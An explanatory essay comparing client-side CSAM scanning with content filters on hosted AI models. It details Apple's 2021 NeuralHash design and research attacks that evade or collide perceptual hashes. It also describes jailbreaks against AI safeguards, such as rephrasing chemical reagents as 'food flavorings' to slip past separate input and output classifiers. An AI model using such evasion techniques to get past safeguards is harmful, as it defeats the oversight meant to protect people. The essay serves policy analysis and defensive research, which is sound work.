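# What the Dispute over Client-Side Scanning Teaches about Filtering AI Models

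## What is client-side scanning, and what does it mean to filter a generative model?

Client-side scanning uses software on a person's own phone or computer to check messages or photos for prohibited material, before the device encrypts them or after it decrypts them. Police and intelligence agencies have lobbied for it since 2018, mainly as a way to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in messaging apps whose operators cannot read what their users send. Filters on generative AI models appear to do a similar job, checking what a user asks a model, or what the model writes or draws in reply, and blocking anything in a prohibited category. Lawmakers have begun to require such filters or something equivalent, most directly in an EU ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. Since 2021, researchers have attacked scanners, estimated their errors and argued over their legality. Whether any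 of that work applies to AI filters depends a good deal on how scanners and filters work.

People use the term "client-side scanning" for different things. Bhardwaj, Guthoff and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Models, Expectations and Implications of Client-Side Scanning*, interviewed 28 experts from child protection, law enforcement, academia and elsewhere. Their descriptions ranged from a check on photos as someone sends them to a program that could read anything on the phone. Antivirus programs and ad blockers also scan on the device, so they literally fit the term too. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in our pockets*, distinguish them by purpose: antivirus software protects the device's owner, while client-side scanning searches the owner's data on someone else's behalf.

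### A photo in an encrypted app

Suppose Ana sends Ben a photo through an app with end-to-end encryption. Ana's phone scrambles the photo so that only her device and Ben's can read it. The company's server passes the scrambled data on, and Ben's phone turns it back into a picture. Anyone in between, such as the internet provider, the app company, or police with a warrant for the server, gets only the scrambled data.

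On a service without end-to-end encryption, the company holds a readable copy of what users upload, and the major providers check it for CSAM. As Abelson and colleagues describe the process, the provider gives its matching software to a curator, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US or the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK, which are legally allowed to keep abuse images. The curator sends back a list of short fingerprints computed from those images. The server compares every upload with the list, human reviewers may look at suspected matches, and confirmed ones may go to the police, depending on local law. NCMEC's tip line received about 32 million reports in 2022. With end-to-end encryption, the provider has no readable copy, so its server can't run this check.

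Client-side scanning moves the check to the sender's phone, where the photo is still readable. The fingerprint list reaches Ana's phone in an ordinary software update. When she attaches the photo, the phone computes the photo's fingerprint and compares it with the list before encrypting anything. If nothing matches, the photo travels as before. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) describes a variant in which the phone sends only the fingerprint to a server for comparison. The phone then doesn't have to store the list, but a third party learns something about Ana's photo.

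The scanner can sit in the messaging app, in the operating system, or deeper in the device. One expert interviewed by Bhardwaj and colleagues pointed out that a user who dislikes an in-app scanner can use a different app. Switching apps does not avoid a scanner in the operating system, which can also access much more of what is on the phone.

What happens on a match is a separate design choice, with three main possibilities.

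- **Warn the user.** Apple's Communication Safety feature looks for nudity in photos on a child's device and shows a warning. Apple receives no indication that the software found anything. (Warning shades into blocking here: if a parent has set a passcode, a child under 13 needs the parent to enter it before viewing the image.)
- **Block the item.** In the simplest design in Lawfare's *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning*, a match stops the app from sending the photo and nothing else happens. The British government wants something close to this for children's phones. According to the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, ministers had been negotiating with Apple and Google to make it impossible for children to take, send or view nude images, and in September 2026 they announced legislation because the companies' offers fell short.
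- **Report the person.** Apple's abandoned 2021 plan, which Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* sets out, would have sent a report to NCMEC once an account passed a threshold number of matches and Apple's reviewers had looked at them.

Abelson and colleagues say their objections apply no matter whom the scanner notifies. This is convincing for the security objections, since all three designs install scanning software that an attacker could subvert, but less so for the privacy objections. A warning that never leaves Ana's phone reveals nothing about her to anyone else, at least until someone changes the software.

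### Matching a list and classifying something new

The fingerprints are hashes, short strings that a program computes from a file. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single bit of the file changes the whole string, so anyone could defeat a list of such hashes by resizing a picture. Scanners therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes, compresses or slightly edits the image. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash are the best-known examples. The drawback is that more than one image can produce a match. The Internet Society notes that perceptual hashes rely on this property, which designers of cryptographic hashes try to prevent.

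List matching finds only images that a curator has already confirmed, and close copies of them. To detect new images, a scanner needs a classifier, which is a model that developers train on examples of prohibited and innocent content so that it can score new items. The score estimates how likely an item is to be prohibited, and a person has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold reduces the number of prohibited items the classifier misses but increases the number of false alarms.

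Classifiers can also scan text as well as images, for instance to detect messages in which an adult grooms a child. The Internet Society expects error rates to be higher for new images than for known ones, and higher still for grooming. Text detection can be crude. Abelson and colleagues note that Europol searches for drug and gun crime with a list of about 5,000 words. Running the same list on everyone's phone would presumably get hunters, journalists and crime novelists reported.

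AI companies use both methods. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes matching files that users upload against hashes from the company's own team and from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and using a Thorn classifier to find images that are not on any hash list. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for outside developers, recommends the same two tools. AI companies therefore do ordinary server-side CSAM scanning as well as the less familiar checking of requests and answers.

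### Counting the mistakes

Whatever the method, every check ends in one of four ways.

| | The item is prohibited | The item is innocent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The system flags it** | True positive (correct alarm) | False positive (false alarm) |
| **The system does not flag it** | False negative (miss) | True negative (correctly left alone) |

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that the system flags, so it uses only the right-hand column. Precision is the share of flagged items that are prohibited, so it uses only the top row. The base rate is the share of all checked items that are prohibited.

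These numbers are easy to mix up, and companies tend to publish only some of them. For example, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the filter on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic. This false-positive rate isn't enough to work out what share of the blocked conversations were harmful, which also depends on how many harmful queries came in and how many of them the filter caught.

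With AI models, it can also be hard to define "innocent". A confirmed abuse image is prohibited almost regardless of who has it, but a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask about growing a virus in identical words. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a filter that deliberately stops such dual-use questions, along with a margin of questions that are very likely harmless. When the filter stops the vaccine researcher's question, it has followed its rules correctly, but the researcher has still lost a legitimate answer. "Wrongful block" here means any legitimate request or answer that a filter stops, including one that its rules require it to stop.

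### A request to a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the company's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Encryption usually protects a request on its way to the server, which has to decrypt it before an ordinary model can process it. Suppose a user asks how to purify a restricted chemical.

The request first goes through an input filter. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), this filter is a separate language model that reads the entire input and predicts whether it is harmful. Its training data come from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed (explaining high-school chemistry) and what is not (purifying restricted chemicals). According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the company's Azure service instead sorts prompts into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each at one of four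 severity levels, and returns an error if a prompt falls in a filtered category at a filtered level.

If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse to answer. The developer has trained the model so that it tends to refuse such requests, and that tendency is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model can do. This refusal training isn't a filter, because no second program inspects the request or the response.

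If the model starts to answer, an output filter checks the text as it appears. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the filter that Sharma and colleagues built scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, based on the text so far. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer, so the user may see only the opening of a reply.

The last stage is account review, which comes afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that accounts that cross certain risk thresholds for biological, chemical or cyber misuse may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers, who can restrict, suspend or ban the account. For CSAM, the company bans the account and reports it to NCMEC. According to OpenAI, the report may include information about the user and the illegal content itself, and NCMEC passes it to the police.

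Real systems are more complicated than this sequence. Anthropic found that attackers could have a model write about "food flavorings" when it meant chemical reagents, so the answer looked harmless to a filter that had not seen the question. It replaced its separate input and output filters with one classifier that reads both sides of the exchange. To save money, Anthropic first screens all traffic with a much cheaper check on the model's internal activity and passes on only what looks suspicious. OpenAI uses a similar two-step arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filters on Fable 5 read files, web search results and stored memory as well as what the user types. If the Azure filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request complete unfiltered and reports this in an error message.

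Filters and refusal training are separate safeguards, though people often call both "guardrails". Sharma and colleagues tested a model against jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get past its safeguards. The model refused 14% of the attempts with only its own training, and the system refused more than 95% once filters were added. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes trained refusals and classifiers as distinct layers, and the company trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. A company can also replace a filter without changing the model. Anthropic did that in August 2026 when it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, and in its tests the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

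### Five points of comparison

| | Client-side scanning | Filters on a hosted AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Who runs the check** | The maker of the app, operating system or device, on the user's own device | The AI company, on its own servers |
| **Who can inspect it** | Potentially anyone who can take the software apart | Company staff and selected testers |
| **What it looks for** | Known CSAM, and in broader proposals new CSAM and grooming | Categories of request and answer, such as help with weapons or hacking |
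| **Who already sees the content** | The sender and the recipient | The user and the company's systems |
| **What follows a match** | A warning, a block or a report | A block or a weaker model's answer, and sometimes account review, a ban or a report |

The table's inspection row leaves out the most detail. At least part of a client-side scanner has to run on the device, so Abelson and colleagues warn that the software may become public along with its hash list or model. Even with the hashes, auditors would need to see the images to know what the list covers, and Lawfare points out that giving more people access to the database could itself spread CSAM. A hosted model's code stays on the company's servers, so outsiders can only send requests and see the responses. Sharma and colleagues published their constitutions but left out some details of the system for security reasons. OpenAI tells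 hired testers which stage of its safeguards blocked them, but doesn't tell ordinary users.

A scanner examines a photo or message that somebody already has, while an output filter examines an answer that the model is still producing. If the filter stops the model early enough, the harmful part is never generated.

Abelson and colleagues argue that moving scanning from the server to the device crosses a boundary between what people share and what they keep private, because the scanner can reach files that would otherwise never leave the phone. A request to a hosted model has already left the user's device, but a person does not necessarily read it. Microsoft says it does not store prompts or answers for filtering, and OpenAI has human experts review suspected child abuse only after a classifier flags it. Some services also offer private inference, which runs the model so that even the operator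 cannot read the conversation.

Users don't always find out about a match. When the filter on Fable 5 diverts a request, Anthropic shows a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. According to the Internet Society, some scanning proposals would tell the user, some would tell only a third party, and some would tell both.

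## How did Apple's 2021 scanning system work, and why was it dropped?

In August 2021 Apple announced that, starting in the US later that year, iPhones and iPads would check photos for known CSAM while uploading them to iCloud Photos, its online photo library. Apple never switched the check on, but its design is still the most fully specified one for client-side scanning, and much of the later argument about attacks and error rates is based on that design.

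The plan covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud, not messages, and users could have avoided the check by turning iCloud Photos off. Apple could have scanned the photos on its servers, as other large providers did, but it argued that its own method was more private because Apple would learn nothing about a user's photos unless the user had a collection of known abuse images. In *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*, Apple (2021) set itself the goal that users would not have to trust Apple, any other single organisation, or even several organisations colluding under one government. Most of the system's complications come from this demanding goal.

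### Building the list

Apple could not legally hold abuse images, so it could not compute their hashes (digital fingerprints) itself or check which images the hashes it received came from. It therefore assumed that the lists might include hashes of other images, either by mistake or because someone had coerced the organisation that supplied them. To guard against this, Apple would keep only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations, in countries under different governments, had submitted independently. A government that wanted to add a protest photo to the list would also have to get it into a second country's database.

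Under the rule, the system would miss any abuse image known to only one country's organisations, a drawback Apple did not discuss. Apple also did not name a second organisation in either of its August documents.

Apple would then "blind" the combined list by scrambling it with a secret number kept on its servers, and build the result into the operating system. Someone who pulled the list out of a phone would see what looked like random data. This was meant to keep people from studying the list, for example to find out which of their own images it would catch.

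Apple could not send one suspect a special list, because every user in the world would get the same signed copy of the operating system. For each version of the software, Apple would publish a root hash (a single fingerprint of the whole encrypted list), which users could compare with the one in their phone's settings. Auditors could visit Apple and check that the list contained only the overlap between the organisations' databases.

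### On the phone

Apple's system was designed to compute a NeuralHash, a number based on how a photo looks, on the user's phone before the photo was uploaded to iCloud Photos. Apple's summary shows a colour photo and a black-and-white copy with the same hash. Like any system that matches photos against a list of known abuse images, it could not find new ones.

The phone then compares the hash with the blinded list using private set intersection, a family of cryptographic methods that let two parties find the items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In Apple's version, only Apple, not Ana's phone, could detect a match.

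A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how this is possible. Call the fingerprint of a listed image $x$ and Apple's secret number $a$. Ana's phone stores $x^a$, computed in a number system where raising to a power is easy and undoing it is practically impossible. Her photo has the fingerprint $y$. The phone picks a random number $b$, encrypts some data about the photo with the key $(x^a)^b$, and sends Apple the encrypted data together with $y^b$. Apple's server raises $y^b$ to the power $a$, which gives $y^{ab}$. If Ana's photo is the listed image, then $x = y$ and the server has just computed the key. If it isn't, the server has a useless number. The phone doesn't know $a$, so it can't tell whether $x^a$ came from its own photo's fingerprint. (The fingerprint determines which place in the list the phone looks up, and Apple fills the empty places with dummy entries.)

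Apple called the encrypted data a safety voucher. It contains the photo's NeuralHash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy. The phone attaches a voucher to every photo it uploads, because attaching vouchers only to matches would reveal which photos matched.

### The threshold

Each voucher had two layers of encryption, so a single match would not let Apple see anything in it. A match let the server open the outer layer. To open the inner layer, the server needed a key that the phone had split into shares, and the server got one share from each matching voucher.

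The splitting method is threshold secret sharing. In Apple's example, a secret is split into 1,000 shares with a threshold of ten, so any ten shares reconstruct the secret, while nine reveal nothing about it. In the simplest case, a threshold of two, the secret is a number marked by the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and the shares are other points on the line. One point is consistent with every possible crossing, but two points fix the line. Higher thresholds use curves that need more points. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes the combination as a new variant of private set intersection that reveals the overlap between two lists only once the overlap is large enough.

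Apple expected to start with a threshold of 30 matching images, which it calculated would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. Apple would learn nothing about a user with fewer matches, whether or not the matches were accidental, so a person who uploaded 20 known abuse images would have gone unreported.

The server could still have counted an account's matches by counting the outer layers it opened. To prevent this, Ana's phone would occasionally replace a real voucher with a synthetic one containing only noise. Below the threshold, the server could not distinguish synthetic vouchers from real matches, or an account with four matches from one with none.

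### Review and report

Once an account passed the threshold, the server could open only the matching vouchers. It would then run a second, independent perceptual hash on the low-resolution copies inside, to guard against harmless pictures that an attacker had altered to match the list under NeuralHash.

Apple's reviewers would look at whatever passed the second check and decide only whether the pictures were CSAM. They could not compare the pictures with the originals, which Apple did not have. If a political image had somehow reached the list, the reviewer would see that it was not CSAM and refer the matter to Apple's engineers. If the pictures were CSAM, the reviewer would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC. Users could appeal to get their accounts back.

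Apple meant the human and technical checks to guard against each other's failures. Reviewers would catch errors in the list or the matching, and a corrupt reviewer could not target anyone they chose, because reviewers could report only accounts that had already passed the threshold.

### From announcement to abandonment

Apple's announcement drew immediate objections. In a letter published by the ACLU (American Civil Liberties Union), a coalition objected to both the iCloud plan and Communication Safety, which Apple had announced together. The first version of Communication Safety could also notify the parents of younger children, and the coalition warned that these notifications could endanger LGBTQ+ children with unsympathetic parents. It also warned that governments could demand more scanning once Apple had built the tools.

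Apple published its threat-model review on 13 August, about a week after announcing the system. According to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021), Apple was trying to answer critics who feared mass surveillance. The review includes the two-country rule, which Apple had not mentioned in its first summary.

On 18 August a developer, Asuhariet Yvgar, announced that he had found NeuralHash hidden in iOS 14.3, a version of the iPhone's software already in use, and had rebuilt it in Python. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported that another user soon produced a collision, meaning two different images with the same hash. Apple replied that it would use a different version for CSAM detection. Still, the episode shows a difficulty with one of Apple's main assurances. In the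 review, Apple repeatedly invited security researchers to inspect the code on the phone, but anyone who can inspect that code can also practise attacking it.

Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and abandoned the plan in December 2022. It kept Communication Safety, which it had released in December 2021.

### The reasons Apple gave in 2023

On 30 August 2023 Sarah Gardner, chief executive of the child-safety campaign Heat Initiative, emailed Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to say that the group would soon campaign publicly for Apple to revive the plan. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied by letter the next day (Apple, 2023). He wrote that Apple had consulted child-safety advocates, human rights groups and technologists, and had concluded that it could not practically build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy.

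Apple changed its mind most clearly about the risk that the system would be repurposed. In 2021 it promised to refuse any request to search for other material, and said auditors could confirm that nobody had added to the list. In 2023 it asked how users could be sure that a tool for one kind of surveillance had not been reconfigured to look for political activity. It added that building the technology for one government might lead to demands from others. Apple did not mention any actual government demand or any flaw it had found in the safeguards. It seems to have accepted its critics' view that a company's promise to refuse is weak protection.

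The other reasons fit the 2021 design less well. Apple warned that scanning everyone's stored iCloud data would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and cited 1.1 billion personal records exposed in breaches in 2021. This is a better argument against scanning on a server, where the company needs readable copies, than against a system whose main attraction was how little the server could read. (Gardner had asked Apple to honour its original plan, but also more generally to detect abuse images in iCloud, so Apple may have been answering the broader request.)

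Apple also pointed to innocent people on other platforms who had got into trouble for sharing ordinary photos of their babies. A parent's new photo is not a copy of anything in NCMEC's database, so Apple's system could have matched it only by accident, and Apple would have seen nothing until there were around 30 such accidental matches. Baby photos are a much more serious problem for a classifier that looks for new abuse images, but Apple had not proposed to use one.

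### Critics of the withdrawal, and the lawsuits

Gardner complained that Apple had already shown how to detect abuse images while protecting users' privacy, and had then "quietly killed" the plan. She also argued that detection respects victims' privacy, because copies of the images of their abuse continue to circulate. Apple did not directly answer this argument in its letter. It wrote instead about Communication Safety, which by then was on by default for children's accounts and covered video as well as photos. That feature may prevent some grooming, but it does nothing about known abuse images that an adult keeps in iCloud.

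Two victims, under the pseudonyms "Amy" and "Jessica", sued Apple in a federal court in California for failing to stop people from storing and sharing images of their abuse on iCloud. They proposed to represent a class of 2,680 people and estimated damages at up to $32.8 billion, according to a Reuters report relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网科技's *躲过328亿美元天价赔偿* (2026). Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case in July 2026 under Section 230, a 1996 law that largely shields online services from liability for what their users post.

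BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reported that Wise found that no existing law requires companies to look for CSAM, and said it was up to lawmakers to fix the problem. She said she had not decided whether Apple's choices contributed to the plaintiffs' injuries. The plaintiffs cannot refile the same claims, and in July their lawyers were considering an appeal. In his blog post *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, the law professor Eric Goldman objected to Wise's treatment of privacy. He argued that keeping people's files private is a basic part of keeping them safe, so losing that privacy would seriously harm everyone.

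West Virginia has made a different attempt, suing Apple under consumer protection law. The state attorney general's office announced the suit in February 2026 in *West Virginia Attorney General Sues Apple for Role in Distribution*. The state seeks damages and a court order that would make Apple adopt effective CSAM detection. It also alleges that Apple's staff described the company internally as the "greatest platform for distributing child porn". According to the announcement, Apple made 267 reports to NCMEC in 2023, while Google made 1.47 million and Meta more than 30.6 million. These figures suggest that a company finds very little CSAM when it hardly looks for it. They do not measure how much each company hosts, since a provider mostly reports what it looks for, and people share far more on Meta's social networks than in a private photo library.

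Apple moved the case to federal court on 1 April, according to Legal Newsline. It argued that it was acting under a federal officer because it reports to NCMEC. The federal court disagreed and sent the case back to state court, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials*. By July 2026 Apple had filed notice that it would appeal, and no court had ruled on whether its failure to scan broke West Virginia law. The state alleges that Apple abandoned a public commitment it made in its 2021 announcement. Other companies may conclude that it is risky to publish a scanning design before deciding to use it.

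### What the cryptography guaranteed, and what it left to trust

Apple's promises about the system would have depended on quite different things.

| What Apple promised | What users would have relied on |
| --- | --- |
| Apple learns nothing about accounts below the threshold | Cryptography, as long as the phone runs the code Apple described |
| The phone checks only photos going to iCloud, and only against the list | Outside researchers inspecting Apple's code |
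| Everyone has the same list | One operating system for all users, and a root hash that anyone can compare |
| The list contains only CSAM | Child-safety organisations in at least two countries, whose images Apple cannot see |
| Reviewers report only CSAM | Apple's instructions to its staff |
| Apple refuses requests to search for anything else | Apple's word |

The first promise was a technical achievement. With ordinary server-side scanning, a dishonest employee or a hacker might be able to read everyone's uploads. Under Apple's design, even someone with full control of the scanning servers could not have used the vouchers to count an account's matches if the number was below the threshold. Critics mostly accepted the cryptography and focused on the rest of the system.

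However, the mathematics guarantees only that Apple learns about nothing except matches, and it would work equally well if the list contained cartoons of a president instead of abuse images. The two-country rule and the reviewers were supposed to prevent such misuse, but Apple acknowledged that someone who corrupted the list and also coerced the reviewers could get innocent people reported. Apple could also have changed the list, the threshold or the two-country rule in an operating system update. Researchers might have noticed, but many phones would probably have installed the update by then.

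## How can the image fingerprints used in scanning be attacked?

Apple's scanner, like the scanners on other companies' servers, used perceptual hashes to recognise copies of known abuse images. Researchers have attacked these hashes by changing a known abuse image until it no longer matches (evasion), by changing an innocent image until it does match (a deliberate collision), and by rebuilding a picture from its hash (inversion). Most of the attacks work in the laboratory. How well they work depends on what the attacker knows and can do, and client-side scanning lets an attacker know and do more than server-side scanning does.

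### From a picture to a string of bits

One of the simplest perceptual hashes, aHash, shrinks a picture to an 8 × 8 grid of grey squares. It then writes a 1 for each square brighter than the grid's average and a 0 for each of the rest, which gives 64 bits (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, 2021).

A 3 × 3 grid works the same way and is easier to follow. In this made-up example, 0 is black, 255 is white, and slashes separate the rows.

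| Picture | Brightness of the nine squares | Average | Hash | Bits that differ from the listed photo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed photo | 200 180 60 / 190 90 50 / 70 40 20 | 100 | 110 100 000 | |
| Brightened copy | 230 210 90 / 220 120 80 / 100 70 50 | 130 | 110 100 000 | 0 |
| Copy with a small white caption | 200 180 60 / 190 90 50 / 70 40 200 | 120 | 110 100 001 | 1 |
| Copy with a wide white caption | 200 180 60 / 190 90 50 / 70 200 200 | 138 | 110 100 011 | 2 |
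| Unrelated beach photo | 210 220 200 / 80 70 60 / 50 60 40 | 110 | 111 000 000 | 2 |

Brightening the photo adds 30 to every square, which also raises the average by 30, so the same three squares stay above the average and the hash doesn't change. The captions change the hash by one or two bits. A scanner counts the bits that differ between two hashes and reports a match if the count is at or below a threshold.

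With a threshold of zero, the scanner catches the brightened copy but misses both captioned ones. With a threshold of two, it catches all three copies but also flags the beach photo. A looser threshold makes such false matches more likely because it accepts more strings. Of the 512 possible nine-bit strings, 10 lie within one bit of the listed hash and 46 lie within two.

PhotoDNA involves the same trade-off. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, ran it on about 200,000 photos of celebrities' faces, without any attacker. At a strict threshold, PhotoDNA falsely matched one pair of different pictures and missed 24.1% of the duplicates. At a looser threshold it missed only 17.8%, but it produced 32 false matches. (They counted some photos of people in nearly the same pose as duplicates, so PhotoDNA probably does better on true copies.)

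The small grid also shows why attacks are possible. The middle square of the listed photo has a brightness of 90, just under the average of 100. Raising it to 105 flips its bit, and hardly anyone would notice. Someone who can compute the hash can find out which small changes alter it.

### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

The hashes that companies use follow the same outline but measure something more informative than brightness. Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's design, but *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) summarises what outsiders have worked out. PhotoDNA shrinks the picture, divides it into 36 overlapping parts, and measures the edges in each part in four directions, which gives 144 eight-bit numbers. PDQ, whose design is public, records the broad pattern of light and dark.

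NeuralHash passes a picture through a neural network that Apple trained to give similar outputs for edited copies of the same picture and dissimilar outputs for different pictures. A last step turns the output into 96 bits, according to *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021).

| | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Developer and year** | Microsoft, 2009 | Meta, 2019 | Apple, 2021 |
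| **Length** | 1,152 bits | 256 bits | 96 bits |
| **What it records** | Edges in each part of the picture | The broad pattern of light and dark | Features that a neural network picks out |
| **Who can study it** | Licensees, under confidentiality agreements, and anyone with a leaked copy | Anyone | Anyone who extracts it from an Apple device |

PhotoDNA and PDQ accept near matches between fingerprints. In Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, the security researcher Eric Rescorla says Apple's 2021 system required identical NeuralHashes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, however, read Apple's documents as allowing near matches too.

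A longer hash can distinguish more pictures, but it doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. On the celebrity photos, PhotoDNA at its looser threshold produced more false matches than NeuralHash, whose hashes are a twelfth as long. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also warn that longer hashes contain more information about the picture, which makes the picture easier to reconstruct.

### Changing a listed image so that it gets through

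Jain and colleagues imagined an offender who has an image on the list and a phone with the scanner installed. The offender can hash as many pictures as they like and read the results, but doesn't know how the hash works. Security researchers call this black-box access, and call it white-box access if the attacker also knows the design. Jain and colleagues assumed that the offender also knew the matching threshold, and looked for the smallest change to the image that would stop it from matching.

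The tests covered aHash, PDQ and three similar hashes, using ordinary photographs. Each hash was attacked in ten rounds, with 1,000 randomly chosen images per round. Every attack succeeded except on a single image under aHash. The altered photos still showed the same scenes. PDQ seemed to require the most visible changes, but even at its loosest threshold, changes too small to notice were enough for about 73% of the images.

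Jain and colleagues did not test PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. Prokos and colleagues later attacked PhotoDNA with less information. They learned only whether two pictures matched, not how far apart their hashes were. They got an altered photo of a boat past PhotoDNA in less than an hour, though this is the only example they show.

In March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) published a much stronger result in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*. They gave the first mathematical description of a function that produced the same hashes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. They used it to alter images so that they evaded PhotoDNA but looked the same as the originals. They report success rates at or near 100% for this and their other attacks, which took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some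 of the attacks work against the version of PhotoDNA now in use.

The obvious countermeasures don't help much. A curator could add altered copies to the list, but Jain and colleagues' attack can produce many versions of the same image, with hashes the curator can't predict. A company could loosen the threshold, but Jain and colleagues estimate that a threshold loose enough to make the attack harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day across messaging services.

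An offender may be able to evade scanning without altering the image. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report on ways to establish where images come from, lists as one attack tampering with the software on the device so that it sends the wrong hash. Prokos and colleagues note that if the phone stores a readable list of hashes, an offender can also check each image against it and send only those that don't match. Apple's blinded list would have prevented this check, but an offender could still have evaded detection by altering an image, since he can compute both the original hash and the new one and only has to make them differ enough.

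### Whether offenders would bother

A scanner can still be useful if most offenders make no effort to avoid it. Rescorla wrote on Educated Guesswork that Apple's whole design was based on the assumption that no one would seriously try to evade it, because anyone worried about the scanner could turn off iCloud Photos. He offered no data on what offenders do.

The millions of reports that large platforms send to NCMEC every year give the argument some support, since many people evidently share abuse images on services that scan for them. But we can't tell from the reports how many others altered their images and went unnoticed.

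A few skilled offenders may also be able to help many unskilled ones evade scanning. Once someone has made an altered copy that gets through, others can share it without altering it themselves, and the scanner will keep missing it until a curator adds the new version. I expect scanning would catch more people in its first months than after evasion tools had spread, though it is hard to guess how quickly they would spread.

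### Making an innocent image match

To create a deliberate collision, an attacker must be able to compute the hash and must know at least one listed hash to aim for. Apple's blinding hid the listed hashes, but as Rescorla noted on Educated Guesswork, anyone who has a listed image can compute its hash, so at least some hashes would become known.

The NeuralHash collision that Cory Cornelius built in August 2021 was only one pair of pictures. Struppek and colleagues then measured how reliably an attacker could produce such collisions. They extracted NeuralHash from a Mac, which gave them white-box access, and used the hashes of 20,580 dog photos as a stand-in for the abuse list. They tried to alter 10,000 other photos so that each had the same hash as one of the dog photos, and succeeded with about 91%.

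Most of the altered photos contained patches of colour, sometimes conspicuous but often hardly noticeable. Struppek and colleagues tried to make each photo match the nearest hash on their list, which is easier than matching one chosen in advance. But an attacker who wants to frame somebody doesn't need to match any particular abuse image.

Prokos and colleagues tried the harder task of matching a given hash, without using knowledge of the inner workings of PhotoDNA or PDQ. They had the target's hash but didn't need the target picture. With 30 randomly chosen pairs of photos, they produced a match every time for PDQ, in about three hours. For PhotoDNA, they report 17 successes in one set of runs and 27 with the best version of their attack, which took about four hours. Microsoft keeps its real matching threshold secret, so they used one that gave no false matches among 157 different photos.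 Deryck and colleagues have since produced exact PhotoDNA collisions in minutes or less.

Someone who wants to get Ana into trouble could send her innocent-looking pictures that match the list and hope that she saves or forwards them. An attacker could also flood the system with false matches to overwhelm its reviewers.

Prokos and colleagues describe a less obvious attack, in which someone alters an illegal image so that its hash matches a political picture. A curator who receives the altered image sees real illegal material and adds its hash to the list. From then on, the scanner flags anyone who shares the political picture. Apple's two-country rule would have made this harder, because the altered image would have had to enter two databases, but nobody at either organisation would have had to be corrupt. (A dishonest provider might not need collisions at all, since researchers have shown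 that a scanning algorithm can hide a second function such as face recognition.)

Human reviewers should notice that a political picture isn't CSAM. Prokos and colleagues reply that end-to-end encryption is supposed to keep the provider from seeing people's pictures at all. A reviewer who rejects a false match has already seen a private picture, and a spy inside the company may have learned who sent it. This is a good argument against a system that discloses every match, but a weaker one against Apple's design, where an attacker would have needed to get about 30 matching pictures into someone's photo library.

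### A secret hash on the server

Apple also planned to check matches with a second perceptual hash on its servers, to reject pictures that someone had altered to fool NeuralHash. The second hash had to be secret to be much use. An attacker at home could keep adjusting a picture until NeuralHash gave the desired result, but without access to the second hash, couldn't test whether it would also pass the check on Apple's server.

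The second hash has to make different mistakes from NeuralHash, in addition to being secret. If pictures that collide under NeuralHash also tend to collide under the second hash, the extra check adds little. Rescorla guessed that Apple's two hashes might have a similar structure and suggested that Apple publish statistics on how much the hashes' errors overlapped.

The extra check also doesn't prevent evasion. When an altered abuse image no longer matches under NeuralHash, Apple's server can't open its voucher, so the server has no picture to check. The check also requires the server to receive a readable copy of whatever the phone flags, which doesn't happen when a scanner only warns the user or blocks a photo on the phone.

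Keeping a hashing algorithm secret for years is difficult. Microsoft required confidentiality agreements for PhotoDNA, but more than 150 organisations use the software, and a working copy leaked. An algorithm that runs only on one company's servers should be easier to protect.

### Rebuilding a picture from its hash

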